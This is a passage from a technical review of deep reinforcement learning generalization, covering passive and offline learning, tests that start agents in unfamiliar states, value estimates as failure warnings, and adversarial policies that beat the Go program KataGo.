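In a second design, the *forked tandem*, the passive agent started as an exact copy of an active agent that had already trained for 25, 50 or 100 rounds. The active agent then stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data, which therefore came from the same policy the copy had started with. The copy's play still collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. The collapse was somewhat slower when the buffer was frozen instead, so that the copy trained on the same million steps over and over. Those steps came from many successive policies, and this variety evidently helped more than an unlimited supply of data from one policy.

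The most informative control removed bootstrapping. The copy learned to predict the total reward that had actually followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports in its appendix that the prediction error fell but the scores still collapsed. The copy predicted rewards well for the recorded actions but got some rare ones wrong, and when it played, it picked whichever action had the highest predicted value. A network with fresh weights also learned to predict the rewards but never played better than at random.

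The evidence on the network itself is less complete. Sharing layers removed the gap, which suggests that the passive network generalizes badly when it has to learn its own features from narrow data. The results on network size are harder to interpret because the main text and the appendix describe opposite effects for both width and depth.

Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that interaction not only gathers data but also limits a network's tendency to assign wrong values where data are missing. Their working conjecture is that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution without strong constraints or built-in assumptions. This goes further than their experiments, which used an algorithm with no protection against extrapolation error. In 2020, Agarwal and colleagues had obtained strong offline results on Atari using the records of a whole training run. Ostrovski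 and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of that data set, which was 200 times as large as their own standard buffer.

### When acting doesn't correct the error

An agent that can add to its data may still fail to correct its value estimates. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term *corrective feedback* for the cycle in which an agent chooses an action it overrates, sees the true result and lowers its estimate. The cycle works reliably if each episode lasts one step, because the reward is then the correct value. In longer tasks, the agent trains toward a target that includes an estimate of the next state's value. If that estimate is wrong, the agent can repeat the step many times and fit the wrong target more closely each time.

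They illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Each episode starts at the root, passes through one of two middle states and ends at one of four leaves, where the agent gets its reward. An agent that chooses at random visits the root four times as often as any one leaf. But the correct value of the root depends on the values of the leaves, so most updates happen where the targets are still wrong. The network also treats some states as similar, so an update at the root can make a correct leaf value wrong.

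Repeated updates would eventually fix this if the values were stored in a table, but they may not with a network or another approximation. Kumar and colleagues proved that in some environments with tree-like structure, the number of rounds of Q-learning needed grows at least in proportion to (1/γ)^H, where H sets the size of the environment. With γ = 0.9, adding 22 to H multiplies this bound by about ten. The bound holds even if the approximation can represent the correct values almost perfectly and every possible transition is available for training.

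They saw similar problems in small environments where they knew the correct values. To rule out gaps in the data, they gave the learner every transition and varied only how often it trained on each one. When these frequencies matched how often the current policy would encounter the transitions, learning could settle on wrong values. Frequencies that imitated a replay buffer made this less common, but learning became unstable, and performance sometimes dropped after the agent had become nearly optimal.

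The DisCor algorithm gives less weight to training steps whose targets are probably wrong. According to *Does on-policy data collection fix errors in off-policy reinforcement learning?* (2020), a summary on Robohub by DisCor's developers, the algorithm raised success rates on six robot tasks by about 50% on average over standard SAC. Since DisCor changes only the weights of the training data, this is good evidence that the choice of data was limiting SAC's performance.

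The tandem experiments don't contradict this, because they measured how far the passive agent fell behind the active one, not how accurate the active agent's values were. An agent that collects 50% of its training data itself can perform as well as an active agent and still have the same errors in its values. Correcting an overrated action usually requires an agent to try it, but trying it helps little if the error comes from a later state that the agent rarely visits.

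### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

Extrapolation error concerns actions that are missing from the data, in states that the data include. Suppose the data for the twelve-cell world contain only episodes of the best policy. The agent never went up in cell 4, but it often moved from cell 3 to cell 4. The target for that move uses the highest action value in cell 4. If the network estimates Q(4, up) as 9 instead of 5, the target for going right in cell 3 becomes 8 instead of 6.

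Cell C is different because no recorded move ends there. No target ever uses its values, so an error at C does no harm during training and matters only if the trained agent later reaches C. An algorithm can therefore avoid unfamiliar actions in its targets and still not learn what to do in an unfamiliar state.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that this second problem now often limits performance. They trained agents offline with IQL, which builds its targets only from recorded actions, then let them continue learning online. During the online phase, they measured how far the agents' actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the agents themselves visited.

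In many of the six tasks, the online phase brought the agents closer to the expert only in the states they visited themselves, while errors on both kinds of recorded data often stayed flat. Error in the agents' own states was the best predictor of their scores. Park and colleagues conclude that, in familiar states, current methods may already learn a policy about as good as the data allow. However, distance from an expert's action is an imperfect measure, since two different actions can be equally good.

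Some poor offline results come from how a method turns learned values into a policy, rather than from missing data. Park and colleagues also compared different ways of doing this with the same learned values. On a simulated walking task, a method that copies the better recorded actions scored 99, while one that looks for the highest-valued action, with a penalty for straying from the data, scored 191.

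### Recent methods on narrow data

Unfamiliar actions still cause problems in current systems. In *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that train on data without rewards and must later produce a policy for any reward function. These agents first learn a compact description of each state. Earlier methods learn it by predicting which states a policy will visit, using bootstrapped targets that may involve actions missing from the data. Jajoo and colleagues instead predict the next few states from the recorded actions.

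On broad data from exploring agents, the new method was competitive with the older ones. It beat all of them on five of six narrower data sets of simulated robots walking and running, over 10 runs each. Adding bootstrapped targets back into the first stage made the final policy worse. All the methods in this comparison also penalized straying from recorded actions when they learned the policy, so the choice of targets mattered even with that penalty.

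An agent that learns a model of its environment can still fail in unfamiliar states. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) repeated the tandem experiment with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict what its actions will do and then practices on those predictions. They did three runs on each of 31 tasks. Besides a tandem agent, they trained a passive agent that could use the active agent's complete records from the start.

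Both offline agents tended to do worse than the active one. In a simple maze, only the active agent reached the goal. The cells along its final path had a median of 650 visits in the training data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's path and 37 for the tandem agent's. Chen and colleagues describe a cycle in which an unfamiliar state leads to wrong predictions and a poor action, which leads to another unfamiliar state. The agent stays in this cycle until the episode ends or it happens to return to familiar states. It may then leave them again, as both offline agents did in the maze.

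The researchers also gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's predictive model at every training step. The performance gap between the two agents nearly disappeared on a hopping task but remained large on a task with a four-legged robot. Wrong predictions therefore explain only part of the failure, and how much they explain depends on the task.

Training on data from more skilled behavior can produce worse agents. Chen and colleagues treated the second half of the active agent's records as expert data, and agents trained on this half alone did worse than those trained on the full records. Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions and found that, in a maze and a robot-hand task, noisier data generally gave better results because they covered more states. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied offline learning for scheduling problems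 and found that performance correlated significantly with coverage of states and actions, but not with the quality of the recorded solutions or any other measured property of the data. Scheduling is a favorable case, though, because its rewards come at every step and match the final objective exactly.

On two of the harder tasks, a four-legged robot running and an arm moving objects, agents trained only on broad, exploratory data did much worse than agents with task data. Chen and colleagues point out that much of the exploration was unrelated to the task. On the running task, combining the exploration and task rewards produced better data than the task reward alone.

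The data may also need to cover sequences of steps, not just single steps. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives an upper bound on estimation error that grows exponentially when the data cover too few of the sequences that a policy produces, and reports significantly worse policies when this coverage is poor.

A small amount of the agent's own experience can make up for much of what is missing. When 10% of its data came from its own play, the passive agent generally did as well as the active agent, much as in the Atari experiments. Chen and colleagues then let the agent collect data only when its prediction error on its own test runs was at least 1.35 times its error on the recorded runs. The agent performed similarly with even less new data, about 5.7% on average over the 31 tasks. But the agent has to act in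 the environment before anyone can calculate that ratio, and Chen and colleagues leave finding a purely offline measure to future work.

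## Tests that start trained agents in states they do not normally reach

An agent that collects its own training data can have gaps as bad as those of the offline agents in the last section, which learned from data collected by others. An ordinary test won't reveal these gaps, because the agent follows its usual path there too. Researchers therefore start trained agents in states off that path. Suitable states are hard to find, because a competent agent must still be able to do well from them. Otherwise, a failure may be due to the starting state rather than a gap in the agent's training.

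### One filled line in Amidar

Witty and colleagues ran such tests in 2018 on Amidar, an Atari game that resembles Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns reward the first time it covers each segment. The game ends when one of five enemies touches the player. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so they could edit the board, and trained agents on it with an improved form of DQN. Every training game started in the same position, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable.

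They used three methods to get an agent into out-of-trajectory states:

- *Random actions*: the agent played normally for 100 to 900 steps and then made 10 or 20 random moves.
- *Human play*: four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from positions in 75 of these games.
- *Other agents' games*: the agent took over partway through a game played by an agent with a different network or training schedule.

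They created unreachable states by editing the opening position. They filled one to four segments, added a new segment, moved one enemy up to 20 steps along its track, removed some enemies, or moved the player. For example, a segment can't normally be filled at the first step, because the player has had no time to cover it.

In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although the rules were the same and the agent had less left to do. Filled segments and new starting positions caused the worst failures. The agent mostly stood still, and the game often ended before the agent had covered a single segment. Policy confounding is a possible cause, since an agent that fills the segments in the same order every game could learn to choose its moves from the pattern on the board.

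The researchers also trained new agents on each kind of edit to check that the edited games were playable. These agents reached 77% of the original agent's normal score with filled segments and 90% with new starting positions, so the original agent's failures on those edits were not due to impossible positions. With enemies removed, the new agents reached only 14%, which makes a low score on that edit hard to interpret.

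Agents that opened each training game with 50 random moves earned almost twice as much reward as the original agent in the edited states and in the positions from human games. They also did better in every other condition, including the normal game. Random openings probably helped because they varied where the player was at each point in the enemies' schedule. Longer training raised the normal score but reduced performance in the edited states. That drop fits the experiments in which agents lost abilities as their data narrowed, but it was small.

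### Atari games made easier

The Amidar experiments covered only one game and agents with similar algorithms. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, applied direct edits much more widely, overwriting values in the memory of 33 Atari games to create over 224 variations. Most of the variations make a game easier. For example, in a variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the cars stand still. A variation of Kangaroo removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw.

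The tested agents had trained with several standard algorithms, all using sticky actions. Every algorithm did worse on the variations overall. The best, IMPALA, still lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played. About 130 people each practiced one of these games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both versions. People did better on the variation in 13 games, slightly worse in one, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

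The comparison favors people in two ways. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations partly because most agents did badly on them, so 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often agents fail on easier games in general. People also had 15 minutes to get used to each variation, while the agents could no longer learn. But neither point explains why an agent that could cross a busy road would have trouble with parked cars.

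Earlier work had found that agents trained on Pong learn to read the ball's height from the opposing paddle, which follows the ball. If that paddle stops moving after it returns the ball, the agents' scores drop. Maps of the screen regions that influence an agent's choice don't reveal this shortcut, because they highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for an agent that plays properly.

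Many of these edits also change how the game works, so the failures reflect both gaps in the training data and changed rules. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a similar problem in drone racing, where policies trained on a single track effectively memorize one trajectory. When one of these policies was moved to a second track, it turned the wrong way after the first gate because its training track had required that turn. A policy trained on many tracks could fly new ones and was only about 15% slower than the single-track policies on their own tracks.

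### Relay evaluation

States from another player's game have an advantage over edited ones. If the other player went on to do well, the state was recoverable, and nobody has to change the environment to create it. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, built a large test on this idea, which they call *relay evaluation*. One agent controls a simulated robot for a while, and then another agent, trained separately, takes over. They call the first agent the *stranger*. The test works as follows:

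1. The stranger makes 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps, and the 100 runs with the highest total reward are kept.
2. Five states are drawn at random from each of these runs, all early enough that the stranger went on for at least another 500 steps.
3. The test agent starts in each state. It fails if the simulator ends the run within 500 steps, which normally means that the robot has fallen.

They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on each of four robots, 160 agents in all. The algorithms were SAC, PPO, TD3 (a successor to DDPG) and a version of PPO that trains the agent to cope with small, deliberately harmful errors in its observations. Each cell of the table gives the failure rate for agents that continue from their own states, followed by the rate for agents that take over from strangers trained with the same algorithm.

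| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | PPO trained on observation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (two legs, full body) | 0.92% → 38.0% | 0.62% → 60.5% | 3.9% → 81.6% | 0.12% → 77.0% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.78% → 26.9% | 0.31% → 36.9% | 0% → 70.1% | 0.64% → 76.2% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.37% → 32.6% | 0.53% → 19.8% | 0.85% → 56.5% | 0.01% → 39.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.63% → 2.7% | 1.1% → 10.0% | 1.0% → 3.5% | 1.3% → 3.8% |

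The first number in each cell is the evidence that the states were recoverable, since an agent with the same body in the same environment almost always kept going from them. On Ant, the failure rate was between about 2% and 10% for every combination of algorithms, presumably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over. The highest failure rate in the experiment was 96.2%, for TD3 agents that took over a Humanoid from agents trained on observation errors.

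The results behind these averages varied widely depending on which two agents were paired. For SAC on Humanoid, the standard deviation was 34 percentage points. Differences in training length also make the algorithms harder to compare, since SAC and TD3 trained for 3 million steps and standard PPO for 1 million. But a lack of skill can't explain why PPO agents did well when started from their own states and failed when started from each other's.

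Lan and colleagues observed that each SAC agent balanced the Humanoid's upper body by holding it in a fixed posture, which differed from agent to agent. An agent that takes over from another therefore has to move the robot from that agent's posture into its own without falling. Most of the failures came soon after the takeover, which supports this explanation. When SAC agents took over from other SAC agents, they failed within 50 steps in 21% of cases and within 100 steps in 31%, compared with 38% over the full 500.

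SAC's failure rate was still about 31% in a test of whether the simulator was too strict about what counts as a fall. In this test, the simulation continued after a fall, and a run counted as a failure only if the robot earned less than 500 points over the next 500 steps, compared with over 2,800 in a normal run.

Training agents with errors in their observations didn't solve the problem, although those agents did somewhat better than standard PPO on Humanoid and Hopper. This training prepares an agent for small errors in its observations of familiar states, but an agent that starts in a posture another agent reached is observing an unfamiliar state accurately.

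### Restarting from the agent's own past

An agent might learn to take over from other agents if it practiced doing so. Lan and colleagues trained extra SAC agents, then started most of a new agent's training episodes from states those agents had reached. With one extra agent, the new agent's failure rate on Humanoid rose, perhaps because it overfitted to that agent's runs. With 16 extra agents, the failure rate fell from 38% to 13%, but training 16 takes 16 times as much additional experience as training one.

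Their cheaper method, *Self-Trajectory Augmentation* (STA), uses the agent's own earlier behavior instead. An agent's posture and route change during training, so its old states can play the part of a stranger's. STA makes these changes to SAC:

1. During training, it stores states that were followed by good rewards over the next 50 steps. "Good" means roughly the best three quarters of recent states.
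2. About one episode in ten starts normally and lasts up to 1,000 steps.
3. For each of the other episodes, STA draws five stored states that still meet a minimum score, and starts from the one with the lowest value estimate. These episodes last at most 100 steps.

If the robot never falls, nine restarts produce 900 steps for every 1,000 steps from a normal start, so nearly half the new data come from restarts. The total amount of experience is the same as for standard SAC.

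The table gives failure rates on Humanoid for different kinds of stranger.

| How the test agent trained | SAC strangers | TD3 strangers | PPO strangers | Strangers trained on observation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAC | 38.0% | 33.6% | 48.8% | 83.8% |
| SAC with a buffer that keeps everything | 34.1% | 24.0% | 43.4% | 80.1% |
| Restarts from 16 other agents' states | 13.2% | 7.8% | 25.0% | 58.1% |
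| Restarts from its own old states, without choosing by value | 19.7% | 9.3% | 26.1% | 64.2% |
| Full STA | 5.8% | 3.8% | 10.0% | 25.2% |

The second row bears on the dispute about old data. In the T-Maze, agents with a larger buffer kept an ability that agents with a small one lost. Here, enlarging the buffer from 1 million to 3 million steps helped only slightly on Humanoid, and on Walker2d the failure rate with SAC strangers rose from 27% to 41%. A restart gives the current policy corrective feedback, which an old transition does not.

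STA also helped on the simpler robots, but less than the 16 extra agents did. With SAC strangers, STA's failure rate was 7.3% on Walker2d and 9.8% on Hopper, compared with 5.4% and 2.6% with the extra agents. The Hopper result depended on the minimum score for stored states, which was tuned separately for each robot. Other settings gave failure rates from 14% to 24%. In normal tests, STA agents scored at least as well as standard SAC agents.

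An STA agent still runs in one posture. When it takes over from a stranger, it moves the robot into that posture and keeps running. Its stored states don't cover all the strangers' states, which suggests that it learned something more general about regaining balance.

STA requires a simulator that can return to any stored state, and the choice of stored states matters. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (2025) points out that if an expert made the stored runs from the normal start, their states will resemble those a good policy visits anyway. *Where It Breaks* (2026) describes another risk with an agent that learned to clear text-based mazes. The agent's saved states changed quickly, but each collection came from only two to five maps and four to twelve episodes. The agent could often succeed when restarted near the end of the task and still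 do worse from a normal start. STA may avoid this partly because about half its data comes from normal episodes.

Practice with handovers can help even if one policy controls the robot throughout. *DeRail* (2026) gave robot policies a new instruction while the robot was already moving toward a different goal. One general-purpose policy, π0.5, succeeded in 27.8% of runs when the switch came at step 30. Training it on its own runs with a switch at step 25, guided by the paper's steering method, raised this to 40.0%. It did about as well when the switch came at step 35, further from the step used in training.

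### Before and after fine-tuning

Relay evaluation can't determine whether an agent could once handle a state reached by another agent and later lost that ability. Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* because they tested the same policies before and after reinforcement learning. They trained a network to imitate expert demonstrations in gridworlds with several rooms, then improved it with reinforcement learning on 50 fixed combinations of layout and task. Finally, they moved the agent's starting point to other rooms from which the task was still solvable.

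The success rates below are for an environment called Four Rooms.

| Policy | Normal start | Start in another room |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 70.4% | 65.0% |
| After REINFORCE | 89.6% | 82.7% |
| After PPO | 89.2% | 15.3% |
| After polychromic PPO | 92.4% | 88.7% |

PPO and REINFORCE look equally good in the normal test, but PPO lost most of an ability the original network had, while REINFORCE improved it. Agents trained with PPO also did worse than the original network from moved starts in three of the other four environments, though by smaller margins. The moved-start test somewhat favors the original network, because Hamid and colleagues chose rooms that this network had visited when they made its choices more random.

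Their method, *polychromic PPO*, rewards groups of runs that are successful and varied. In these gridworlds, runs count as different if they pass through different sets of rooms. The method also returns to states along a run and tries several continuations from each, which again requires a simulator that allows resets. Either the reward or the extra continuations could have broadened the data, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

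### Value estimates as a warning

It would be useful if an agent's own value estimates revealed that it was in trouble. The two main studies seem to disagree about this. Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar agent always overestimated the value of out-of-trajectory and unreachable states, and that the overestimate was larger where the agent did worse. Lan and colleagues found that SAC's estimates were lower in unfamiliar states, and lowest in those where it went on to fail:

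| Robot, with SAC strangers | Agent's own states | Strangers' states it handled | Strangers' states it failed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 590 | 305 | 103 |
| Walker2d | 522 | 394 | 298 |
| Hopper | 363 | 355 | 337 |

The findings differ partly because the two studies measured different things. The Amidar study compared each estimate with the reward the agent went on to earn, while the relay study compared estimates across states. Suppose an agent's estimate is 100 points in a familiar state, where it earns 100, and 60 in an unfamiliar state, where it earns 10. The estimate is 40 points lower in the unfamiliar state but still 50 points too high, so both findings can be true.

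But that can't be the whole explanation, because SAC's estimates were sometimes too low. On Humanoid, SAC earned about 2,733 points in 500 steps, or 5.5 per step, from the strangers' states it handled. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, the correct value would be around 550, far above the estimate of 305. In the agent's own states, the same calculation gives about 565, close to the estimate of 590.

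Differences between the tasks could explain this. Amidar has no negative rewards, and an agent that stands still earns nothing, so its estimates can hardly be too low. A running robot earns points on every step, so its estimates could be much too low. Robots also fall often early in training, so a network may learn to associate strange postures with little further reward. The Amidar agent could not have learned anything similar about a board that starts with filled segments.

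The algorithms differ too. DQN's targets tend to be too high, and the improved version only reduces this bias. SAC normally trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in its targets. That may push its values down, but neither study tested whether this was the cause.

Even SAC's estimates have a serious weakness as an alarm. They averaged 140 in states from strangers trained on observation errors where SAC coped, and 145 in states from TD3 strangers where it failed, so no single threshold would separate these two groups on average. On Hopper, the gap in estimates between success and failure is also small compared with the spread. STA uses the estimates for an easier task, picking the least promising of five candidates, and a wrong choice wastes only one short training episode. Even so, choosing by value had no consistent benefit on Hopper.

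How a state is chosen for testing may also affect whether a network's predictions are too high or too low. *Shape Your Body* (2026) used a value network to judge new designs for a robot's body. As the designs moved away from a reference design, predicted and actual performance both declined smoothly. Serious overestimates appeared when an algorithm searched for the designs with the highest predicted values, because the search found designs that the network misjudged. The strangers' states are more like the designs in the gradual test because they weren't chosen for their high values, while an agent that compares many possible actions is more like the search algorithm.

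*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports this problem with a language model that proposed actions for a robot. Some proposals made no sense, such as picking up a table, but value networks scored some of them highly and the robot's planner selected them. The remedy was to train several value networks and reject a proposal if their estimates differed too much. The variance of the estimates was about ten times as large for the senseless proposals as for familiar ones. The thresholds came from examples known to be invalid, so this result doesn't guarantee that disagreement will reveal other kinds of unfamiliar state.

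Other methods don't use value estimates. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) trains one network to reproduce the outputs of a second, fixed network on familiar observations. A large mismatch on a new observation indicates that it is unfamiliar. The method needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) learns how states normally follow one another, flags transitions that don't fit, and can guarantee a chosen detection rate.

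Detecting an unfamiliar state is different from predicting a failure. On Humanoid, SAC agents coped with 62% of the states they took over from other SAC agents, even though almost none of those states resembled their own. An alarm for every unfamiliar state would have been wrong in most of these cases. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* acknowledges that recent policies can often handle brief, mild departures from familiar situations, and tries to flag only departures likely to affect performance.

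### Showing people what happens off the path

A developer can't learn from a failure rate what the agent will do. People often judge an agent from videos of its normal runs, which show only its usual path. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) proposed showing people how the agent behaves from states it rarely visits. They let the agent act until a random moment, when a second policy, designed for exploration, takes over and steers it to such a state. The agent then resumes control, and the video shows what it does from there.

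The exploring policy uses only legal moves, so the agent can't end up in an impossible position. But this also means the method can't prepare an agent to start in an unreachable region or to handle a change in physics that affects every state. It may still help if a local change, such as a patch of ice, pushes the agent off its path and everything else works as before.

The study tested the idea on people recruited online. Its agent had learned to reach a goal from one room of a four-room gridworld but usually failed when it started in another. Each participant watched ten videos, which showed either ordinary runs, runs containing the moments when the agent was most certain of its action, or counterfactual runs. Participants then had to pick out the agent's real behavior in the unfamiliar room from three videos. In a second task, they predicted whether an agent would succeed from a given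 state.

| Videos shown | Picked the right behavior | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary runs | 4% | 63% |
| Moments of high certainty | 15% | 64% |
| Counterfactual runs | 36% | 69% |

Guessing would give 33% in the first task, so people who saw counterfactual runs did hardly better than chance. The others did much worse than chance, probably because one of the wrong answers showed an agent that always succeeded. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation will do well everywhere. Seeing the counterfactual runs seems to have corrected that belief without teaching people what the agent would do instead. Each group in the first task had only ten people, and the differences in the second task were not statistically significant. The exploring policy was written by hand for a simple grid, and a larger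 environment would need one that can find unusual states on its own.

Later research has mostly used counterfactual runs to explain a particular choice. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes six works that compare an agent's run with an alternative in which one or more actions differ. In one, a user proposes an action and the agent's policy continues from there. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) applied the general idea to a swinging two-link arm and a simulated moon landing. The alternatives were worse than the runs that scored highest on its new measure, which the paper takes as evidence that the agent had followed the best path.

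If the agent's own policy finishes the alternative run, a bad result may mean that the deviation was a mistake or that the agent can't act well after it. In the twelve-cell world, an agent that steps up from cell 4 into A loses only 2 points if it goes straight back. An agent that has forgotten what to do in the passage would stay there until time ran out, and a viewer could easily conclude that stepping up was a disastrous choice.

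## Failures found in Go programs, vehicles and robots

Most of the agents described so far acted in toy worlds, video games and simulators that researchers could change. Failures in real use show that skilled systems can also have serious weaknesses, but they seldom reveal the cause. To identify it, someone would have to train a second copy of the system with the gap in its training data filled and everything else unchanged. Research on Go comes closest to such a test. Researchers found a serious weakness in the strongest open-source Go program, its developer changed the training data in response, and the researchers attacked it again.

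### How self-play selects positions

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 board. Connected stones of one color form a group. A player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

The Go program KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs probabilities for the next move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search then tries out promising moves and evaluates the positions they lead to, which produces better moves than the network alone would. The number of *visits* per move measures how much the program searches. The network trains on these games to predict the eventual winner and the moves that the search selects, and the improved network plays the next games. In Go Magic's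 *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, an interview published in March 2026, KataGo's creator says he named it after kata, the martial arts forms that people practice without an opponent.

KataGo's training site lists more than 106 million training games since November 2020, with 5.4 billion rows of training data. These cover a tiny fraction of Go's roughly 10^172 possible states, so the network has to generalize almost everywhere. It can do this well only for the kinds of position that self-play produces often. Both sides choose moves that the current network and search rate highly, so positions reached only through low-rated moves are rare. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites a related finding by Trudeau and Bowling that the training signal for important states deep in the game can be weak if self-play always begins from the initial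 position.

Self-play can also preserve an error because both sides share it. Suppose the network rates a black group as safe when White could capture it. The same network plays White, so White's search barely explores the capturing moves and White plays elsewhere. The group survives, and the game record seems to confirm that it was safe. An agent can therefore collect all its own data and still miss the feedback that would correct its errors.

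### An opponent trained to win against KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of a copy of itself. They kept training data only from the attacker's moves. When searching ahead, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. A new network would lose every game against a strong program, so the attacker trained first against early versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with more search.

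The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. This worked almost every time when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and repeated the training.

The second attacker found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group that loops around some of the attacker's stones and joins itself. The attacker then surrounds the loop and captures it. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

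Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. All of these positions can be reached by legal moves, so they resemble the out-of-trajectory states of the previous section, except that here the opponent leads the agent into them.

For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence, and its value estimate often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. The simulated robots in relay evaluation, by contrast, tended to have lower value estimates in states where they went on to fall.

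Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, but the attacker trained against KataGo rarely beat them without further training. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players applied its strategy much more successfully. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

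Go players, including professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. That use had tested the program mainly on positions that arise in ordinary play.

### Were the positions missing from the data?

Wu thinks the weakness comes partly from the training data. He told Go Magic that loops probably do occur in self-play, but very rarely, so the network extrapolates from ordinary groups. Rules that work for ordinary groups can fail for loops. For example, players can usually tell whether an eye is real by looking at the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more of them, the eye is normally false, because the stones around it are not securely connected and the opponent can capture some of them. In a loop, those stones may be connected the long way around, so two eyes that look false can keep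 the whole group alive. A network that has learned something like this rule will misjudge some loops, even though the rule works in nearly all its training games.

An older experiment supports the idea that rare positions cause such errors. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, fills the whole board and contains more than a dozen connected stones that look ready for capture. Capturing them at the wrong moment loses a larger fight. Wu says a program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" at this problem.

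He therefore trained KataGo on it, as described in Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*. Training continued from an existing strong network for one week on 28 graphics processors. The main difference from earlier training was that about 70% of the self-play games started from positions in the problem. KataGo came to follow most of the existing human analysis and also found some important new moves. The rules and the learning method had not changed, so a lack of relevant positions was probably the main obstacle. But this training concentrated on a single problem, whereas cyclic groups can appear anywhere on the board and in countless forms.

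Wu was already using a milder version of this remedy. Posting as lightvector (2021), he wrote in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* that every month or so he had KataGo start some games from positions that people had supplied and play them out. If the supplied moves turned out to be good, KataGo learned them as it did any others.

In December 2022, the developers began starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. At the late-2026 rate of about 408,000 games a week, that would be about 330 games a week. This training was enough to stop the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits per move.

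Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, using about half as much computation as the original attack. Its win rate recovered to 47% against networks using 4,096 visits and 17.5% against networks using 100,000. It still won by capturing loops, but in a slightly different way.

Adding some of the missing positions to the training data stopped the first attack, which suggests that their absence contributed to the weakness. The second attack still worked, so a few examples were probably not enough to teach the network how loops work in general. Each batch of examples seems to correct the network's judgment of similar positions but leave errors in others.

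Wu gives a reason why there are so many others. The outcome of a fight between groups depends on how many empty points each group has next to it, which of these they share, how large their eyes are, and whether a third or fourth group is involved. Ten such features with three settings each would give 59,049 combinations. Self-play explores the ordinary combinations fairly well, but what the network learns doesn't carry over well enough to loops. People can usually pick up the concept from a few examples.

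### Three defenses

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested how well such defenses work. They trained new attackers against later versions of KataGo, whose developers had raised the share of games with supplied positions to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng's team also built two defenses of its own.

In one defense, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn over nine rounds. In each round, they first trained KataGo until it could beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The attacker was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games, more than 200 times the share the developers had started with.

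The other approach replaced the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which most layers combine information only from neighboring points, so a loop that spans much of the board might be hard to recognize. Tseng and colleagues trained a *vision transformer*, in which every layer can relate distant points directly. It learned only from its own games and, with enough search, reached the level of top human players.

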